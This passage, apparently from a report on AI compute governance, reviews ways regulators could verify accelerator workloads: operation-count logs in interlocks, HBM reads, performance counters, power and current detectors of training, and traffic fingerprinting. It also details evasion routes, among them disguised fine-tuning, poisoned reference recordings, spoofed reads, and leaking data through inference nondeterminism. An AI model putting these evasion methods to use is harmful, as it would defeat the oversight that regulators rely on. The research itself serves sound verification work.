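Petrie and Aarne propose such a record as an example of what guarantee processors could do. Each interlock would log the computation that could have influenced the data in its accelerator, and would send that log with any data that leaves the accelerator.

1. The operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then on again.
2. Each interlock creates a new identity for the session and sets its own count of operations to zero.
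3. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock puts the entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock reads the log and adds any accelerators missing from its own. If both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

The log needs a separate entry for each accelerator to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the interlocks kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for B, which correctly add up to 3,000.

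Each log entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators would be roughly 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange in training. When a finished model leaves the system, a signed certificate can be attached with the log, so that anyone who later combines the model with other data can still avoid double counting.

Data from outside the system is harder to handle, because an operator could train up to a limit, export the result and bring it back as supposedly new data with no history. Petrie and Aarne suggest recording a digital fingerprint of all incoming data and requiring an auditor to confirm where it came from. Alternatively, the system could accept outside data only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Small amounts could enter without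 an explanation, as long as the interlock kept track of the total.

In the synthetic-data example, the scheme would work well if the text passed directly from 1,000 monitored accelerators to a monitored trainer. The trainer's log would have about 1,000 extra entries, and the total would include the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP used to write the text. But Petrie and Aarne note that the scheme may miss work on messages that are never sent, such as failed attempts at reasoning examples. If 900 of the accelerators produced no usable answers and sent nothing, the trainer's log wouldn't include their work.

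### The local count

All these steps add up numbers that the interlocks must already have. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed since it was switched on. They suggest getting this count from the accelerator's performance counters, the code of the programs it runs, or an estimate based on its power use.

On a single accelerator, nothing happens in steps 3 and 4. The log has one entry, so the scheme depends on that entry being correct. A monitor can't work out that entry from the amount of traffic on the links, because a small model and a large one can send the same number of tokens but do very different amounts of arithmetic.

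A link monitor with a reliable clock can at least calculate the maximum number of operations an accelerator could have performed. A Rubin running at its rated 16-bit speed can perform at most about 10²² operations in a month, and the example chat service would perform about a tenth as many. The maximum rises almost ninefold if the operator might be using Rubin's 4-bit training format.

Confirming that an accelerator is working alone is enough for the highest thresholds. Even at its full 4-bit rating, a Rubin would need nine years to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, so a monitor could certify a shorter run without measuring its arithmetic. It isn't enough for Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²² FLOP, which the same accelerator could in theory reach in just over three days. After that, only a local count of operations could distinguish a permitted run from one that needed approval.

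### Splitting a workload, and leaving small ones alone

Any exemption for small workloads gives a large operator a reason to divide its work. Scher and Thiergart argue that a state could split a large training run among several data centres that each look harmless, for example by replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could still afford it. They conclude that it may be difficult to exempt even data centres with a few hundred or a few thousand accelerators from monitoring.

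Splitting a training run across sites still sacrifices some speed or quality, and the sites have to exchange updates. Splitting a chat service or a group of agents into separate accelerators barely reduces performance. Rules based on the size of a group of accelerators are therefore weakest for the workloads that are already hardest to identify with a link monitor.

Supporters of these systems reply that the exemption for small workloads is deliberate. Scher and Thiergart want to exclude as much hardware as they safely can, to spare people such as owners of personal computers and to keep verification affordable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unverified computing power. They don't expect this to stop the system from governing the most powerful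 models, which they consider the most likely source of serious international risks. O'Gara and colleagues prefer to focus on the few companies at the frontier rather than the many start-ups and universities that use the same hardware.

The reply is convincing for rules that limit the training of new frontier models, since no operator can train one on a single accelerator in any useful time. It is weaker for rules against misuse, because people can download a finished model whose training far exceeded the exemption. Barnett accepts unrestricted inference only on the assumption that existing models aren't catastrophically dangerous. If one were, he argues, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it, and might find this prohibitively difficult.

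Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that large training runs are the right thing to monitor if a dangerous model doesn't exist yet, but that governments may have to monitor inference once one is widely available. Today's open-weight models seem to fall between these two cases. GLM-5.3-Flash can build a browser exploit with some human help and fits in one B200, so none of the rules based on links, chip counts or training computation would apply to someone who rented a B200 and ran the model on it.

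## What other measurements show about a single accelerator

A regulator can also measure the accelerator itself. Petrie and Aarne list four sources of information besides network traffic: the contents of HBM, the programs the accelerator runs, its performance counters and its power use. Each one requires the verifier, the party checking on the operator, to trust something different.

| Source | What it can reveal | What the verifier has to trust | Main cost |
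|---|---|---|---|
| HBM contents | the model, its training state and users' text | the accelerator and every component the data passes through | access to private data |
| Program code | the type of calculation | that the accelerator runs the code as sent | separate analysis for each type of accelerator |
| Performance counters | operations, memory use | the accelerator and the software that reports the readings | from almost nothing to a 54-fold slowdown |
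| Power | how hard the chip works, and in what rhythm | the meter and its wiring | equipment and access on site |

Program code reaches the accelerator over the host link, so a link monitor can already record it unless the operator encrypts the link. The other three sources need separate access. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several sources, because an operator would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

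### Reading the memory directly

Nvidia's accelerators can let another device read their HBM over PCIe. The device could be a guarantee processor in a spare slot. Each tray in an NVL72 rack has eight slots for PCIe drives, and Petrie and Aarne note that some may be empty. A network card, the component they favour as an interlock, can also read the HBM this way, so it could reach data that never crosses the network.

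At 64 GB/s, copying all 80 GB of an H100's memory takes 1.25 seconds. A guarantee processor would rarely need a full copy. A 140 MB sample, one thousandth of a 140 GB model, takes about two milliseconds to read and is more than enough to compare with a published model.

Reading an accelerator's HBM directly could fill some of the largest gaps in a link monitor's record. A guarantee processor could detect fine-tuning inside the package by comparing the weights in HBM with those the operator originally loaded. It could also look for an optimizer's running averages, which ordinary inference doesn't need.

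The training state may take some work to find. In the low-rank fine-tuning example, it is only 3.3 GB beside 140 GB of frozen weights. Memory that keeps changing isn't necessarily a sign of training, because the KV cache changes with every token. The guarantee processor would have to know, or work out, what the software had stored in each part of the memory. It would also have access to users' conversations, so everyone involved would have to trust it to keep them private.

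Petrie and Aarne also caution that a sophisticated operator may be able to spoof the reads, because the data physically passes through several components on its way to the guarantee processor. They add that confidential computing may block the reads entirely, as it did in early 2025. Nvidia might have to change this anyway to let several servers work together efficiently in confidential mode, but a regulator can't count on that.

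A verifier can also test the memory without reading it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for cases where neither the server nor the accelerator can be trusted. In one, the accelerator calculates a digital fingerprint of a large block of data, and the verifier times how long this takes. An H100 can read 70 GB from HBM in about 23 milliseconds, but fetching the same amount from the server's memory over PCIe takes more than a second.

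A test that fills nearly all of the HBM with the verifier's data could work well with a link monitor. A hidden model's weights would have to be removed from the HBM and reloaded after the test, and the monitor could see that large transfer on the host link. But the accelerator can't do much useful work during such a test, so frequent tests would take up much of its working time. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use and don't claim that they are proof.

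### Performance counters

Accelerators have built-in counters that engineers use to find out why a program is slow. These counters can record how many operations the chip has performed and how it has used its memory. A rule based on computation needs a count of the operations performed on the chip, which a link monitor does not provide.

The counters are only as reliable as the software that reads them. Monfared and colleagues point out that someone with full control of the server can reset them, suppress them or report false values, and that even an H100 has no sealed log of its own activity.

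Taking detailed readings can also slow a job down a lot. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system that used 24 counters to identify different kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy. It relied on a debugging tool that added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally takes an hour would take 13 to 54 hours.

A chip designer could make the readings faster and harder to falsify by checking them inside the accelerator. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes this as a defence against attacks that alter a GPU's calculations. At the end of each short period, the counters would store their values with the time and restart from zero. The GPU's internal network would carry the values to a dedicated circuit in the GPU when it had spare capacity, without involving the CPU. The circuit would compare them with a profile from a normal run of the same program. Existing accelerators don't have this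 circuit.

### Power and the amount of computation

A meter on the power cable doesn't depend on any of the operator's hardware or software. Every operation uses energy, so it might seem that the verifier could calculate the number of operations from the electricity bill. The basic relation is

E = rC + E₀

where E is the energy used, C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ is the energy for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The meter measures only E. If E₀ is small, 50 operations at two units of energy each look the same as 100 operations at one unit each.

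The energy per operation varies a lot with the number format, the values the chip is multiplying, the voltage and the distance the data travels. The operator controls all of these. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the variation on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, and calculated how much hidden work a power record could not rule out.

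In the worst case, hidden work could amount to 116% of everything the A100 could do in the declared number format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. To be cautious, the team assumed that every unknown favoured the operator at once, which may not be possible in practice. But they also found a way of running the chip that hid at least 41%.

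The limit is much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and measure how much energy it should take. With the strictest set of conditions, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the possible hidden work to 5.9%. That would be a strong check on a large training run, since a developer could hide only a small part of it.

An energy budget is a weak check on low-rank fine-tuning. Over a month, 5.9% of an A100's capacity is about 42 hours at full speed. The earlier fine-tuning example would take about five hours at half the A100's rated speed, so even the best energy budget in the study would leave room for several such runs.

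### Telling training from other work

Total energy leaves out most of the information in a power record. Training repeats a cycle of calculating gradients and updating weights, so the accelerator's activity has a characteristic rhythm. In 2026, two teams tested how well software could recognise this rhythm.

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide to data-centre staff, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. Recording them doesn't measurably slow the GPU, and they contain nothing from the model or its data. The team collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as video rendering, physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

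They then built a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on how to classify each stretch of readings. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On ordinary workloads, it was at least as accurate on a GPU model that was not in its training data. A regulator might therefore be able to use one detector for many types of Nvidia accelerator.

The rhythm was essential. The paper also looks at the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, which is high in training because the accelerator uses each weight for many tokens at once. But reading a long prompt uses weights in the same way. Of 286 configurations that weren't training, 101 had a ratio in the training range, so the average ratio alone can't separate training from other workloads.

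At this accuracy, the detector would still raise many false alarms in a large data centre. It classified about 3% of non-training periods as training, so if a regulator ran one 30-second check on each of 1,000 accelerators that were all running inference, the detector would flag about 30 of them. The regulator could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

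The readings also come from software that the operator may control. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware prevents anyone from changing the values and that a secure channel carries them to the verifier. Kimpson and colleagues note that these protections don't exist yet.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this dependence by measuring the electric current from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They ran inference and three types of training, including low-rank fine-tuning, on each of 17 open-weight models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, and recorded every combination ten times. They also recorded 25 other workloads, for a total of 930 recordings.

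Their detector, also a random forest, sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no examples of. The clearest sign of training was the weight update. The accelerator spends most of a training step multiplying matrices, which draws a lot of power, but during the update it mostly moves numbers in and out of HBM, so the current drops briefly. Accuracy was still around 93% with less than a hundredth as many samples per second, so much cheaper recording equipment might be enough.

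Both teams also tested their detectors on training runs they had disguised. Disguised low-rank fine-tuning was the hardest case in both experiments. Rahman and Tajdari's detector recognised 42.6% of it, and Gargiulo and Kulp's recognised 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule based on detecting the weight update. These rates are for disguises that the detectors had no examples of. When Rahman and Tajdari added examples, their detector recognised all of the disguises.

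Rahman and Tajdari's detector did far better on training that used several GPUs. It recognised at least 99.6% of every disguised version, partly because the GPUs had to exchange data in recognisable patterns. Rahman and Tajdari describe the single-GPU case as much less important, which is true if the aim is to stop someone from secretly training a frontier model. For a regulator worried about a single accelerator, the single-GPU case matters more. The built-in readings work best on training that a link monitor would probably have detected anyway, and worst on the kind most useful to someone with one accelerator.

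Disguised training was 28% to 69% slower than ordinary full fine-tuning in four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. That slowdown would be a severe problem for a developer whose training run already takes months on thousands of accelerators, but it matters much less to someone whose run would otherwise take an hour.

### Comparing current with declared work

A regulator who looks for training needs examples of it, including ways operators might disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that avoids this need by checking for departures from a declared workload. The operator declares what the accelerator will run, the verifier records the supply current while it runs only that, and software later raises an alarm if the current looks different.

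The experiment also used a current probe on an H200, but its recordings were much longer, totaling 23.4 hours. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. Using only these recordings, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, even though it had never been given an example of training.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training in the declared inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and for the rest, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. A regulator who ran such a monitor continuously would have a good chance of detecting an hour of fine-tuning, even if the operator split it into short pieces.

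There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the accelerator was idle for all except 28 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is so little data that the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 busy accelerators would have thousands of false alarms an hour.

The method depends on the original recordings, called the reference, and Kimpson tested what happens when they are flawed. When the verifier failed to record the idle accelerator, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. This makes the monitor useless, but the fault would be obvious.

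Other mistakes were harder to notice. One part of the reference teaches the software what declared work looks like, and the other sets how unusual a signal has to be to cause an alarm. When idle recordings were in the second part but not the first, the software treated idling as very unusual and so raised the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes, but it raised no alarms on declared work, which is also how a perfect monitor would behave on that work. A dishonest operator could cause a similar failure by training a model while the verifier was making the reference.

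Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with training they run themselves. Spreading them out is important even if the operator is honest. In a small additional test, a monitor using references from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

He also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on his own recordings. One version detected all three hidden training runs but also classified all ordinary prompt reading as training. Another made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden runs. His recordings and theirs came from the same model of GPU, but the recording equipment and settings differed. This suggests that a detector from one laboratory may not be reliable elsewhere until someone has tested it on the workloads there.

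| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | nine built-in readings | current | current |
| Accelerators | nine models | one H200 | one H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 recordings of 5 seconds, plus 680 of disguised training | 23.4 hours |
| Result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | all 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Disguised low-rank fine-tuning | 42.6% detected | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | not tested |

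Kimpson tested only one model, with 168 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the models AI companies usually offer customers. An operator with many models and a changing number of users would have to declare and record far more kinds of work, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work in that case. Gargiulo and Kulp's models were larger, but their inference recordings contained only prompt reading, while a real service spends much of its time generating tokens. None of the three studies, including Rahman and Tajdari's, tested an accelerator from another manufacturer.

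### Harmful and harmless inference

Even a perfect detector of training would have missed the development of the Chrome exploit, which took only inference. A detector that sorts work into training, inference and other work would label both an attack on a browser and a repair of its code as inference.

Kimpson's method avoids fixed categories, but an alarm means only that the accelerator did something the operator hadn't declared. In his tests, the monitor stayed in alarm almost constantly during ordinary calculations unrelated to AI. It also couldn't distinguish a run that trained a model from one that discarded every update. If the operator has declared a general chat service, a harmful conversation is part of the declared work.

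More detailed measurements might reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from computing hardware to recover a network's design and weights. Others reconstructed users' text from the experts that a mixture-of-experts model used for each token. A regulator who could do this reliably with a current probe might be able to recognise a dangerous model or even a dangerous conversation. But the probe would be as intrusive as a monitor that reads the host link, and operators would have good reason to keep it out of their buildings.

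Reading HBM is a more direct way to identify the running model. A regulator could learn from it that the accelerator contains GLM-5.3-Flash with altered weights, which no power meter in these experiments could show. The regulator would still need the text to find out what the user is doing with the model.

### Recording all data-centre traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to preserve that text without giving it to the verifier. Recording devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would calculate digital fingerprints of the traffic and send only those to the verifier, while the operator kept the data.

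The verifier could later choose some fingerprints at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would repeat the calculations to check that the declared model produced those outputs. It wouldn't have to check very many, because if the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record.

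The design has a practical advantage over flexHEG because it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, give each side its own copy of the signals it needs to check. The design also works with unmodified accelerators, so one set of devices could cover a data centre full of old and new chips.

But the devices would record only outputs. Cankaya and colleagues say that their system prevents the removal of a hidden workload's results but doesn't directly prevent the workload itself. An accelerator could fine-tune a model for a month without sending anything through the recorded cables. The operator would then have to get the model out unnoticed, or use it inside the data centre and still get its answers out.

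This is a serious obstacle to stealing a large model, but less of one to stealing a small result. Repeated calculations don't always match exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. The chat service in the earlier example generates 3,000 tokens a second, so it could leak up to 300 bits a second. At that rate, a 26 MB adapter would take eight days to leak, and a 10 KB program less than five minutes. The team expects the leak to be smaller if inference can be repeated more exactly.

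For misuse by customers, the record could be more useful than any measurement of the accelerator, because investigators could reread a suspicious conversation after an attack. That would work best where the data-centre company runs the model itself. If a customer rents an accelerator and encrypts the connection, the customer may be the only one with the keys, and the company would then be storing months of data it couldn't read.

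The system exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. They assume that inspectors can rule out any other communication with the outside, such as through a hidden radio transmitter. The system would not cover a private accelerator in somebody's office.

### Monitors inside the package

A monitor inside the package could observe the calculation itself. The most informative of the interlock positions that Petrie and Aarne describe would be those on the path between the compute dies and HBM. A monitor there could count operations, detect changes to the weights and compare the weights with those of known models, whether or not anything crossed a link. An operator would also find it much harder to falsify a signal that never leaves the chip.

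Memory manufacturers may make this easier. Petrie and Aarne report that Samsung and other makers of HBM are trying to add small processors to the memory stacks to do some calculations there. The same processors could take snapshots of the memory or repeat a small share of the accelerator's calculations to check them. Memory stacks are also simpler than accelerators and vary less between manufacturers, so one design might work in many products.

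Nvidia's GPUs may already contain some of the necessary hardware. Each reportedly has between 10 and 40 small processors for jobs such as security and communication with the CPU, and one of them can access the whole chip, including the memory controllers. Nvidia could in principle turn that processor into a monitor with a firmware update, which would be far quicker than designing a new chip. But only Nvidia could do this, and outsiders would struggle to verify what the firmware does because the chip's design is secret. The US government might accept this arrangement, but China probably would not.

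A purpose-built monitor would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in monitors would displace older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started work, which would be between late 2030 and late 2034 if they started in January 2027. They assume that total computing power keeps growing as fast as it has recently. If growth slowed, the old accelerators would remain important for longer.

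Even the later date is probably too early for single-accelerator workloads. A company that needs 100,000 accelerators for a frontier model can't compete using outdated ones, but someone who needs only one can keep using an old one. An H100 made in 2022 can run better models of the same size as developers publish them, for as long as the chip works, and monitors built into newer packages won't record those workloads.
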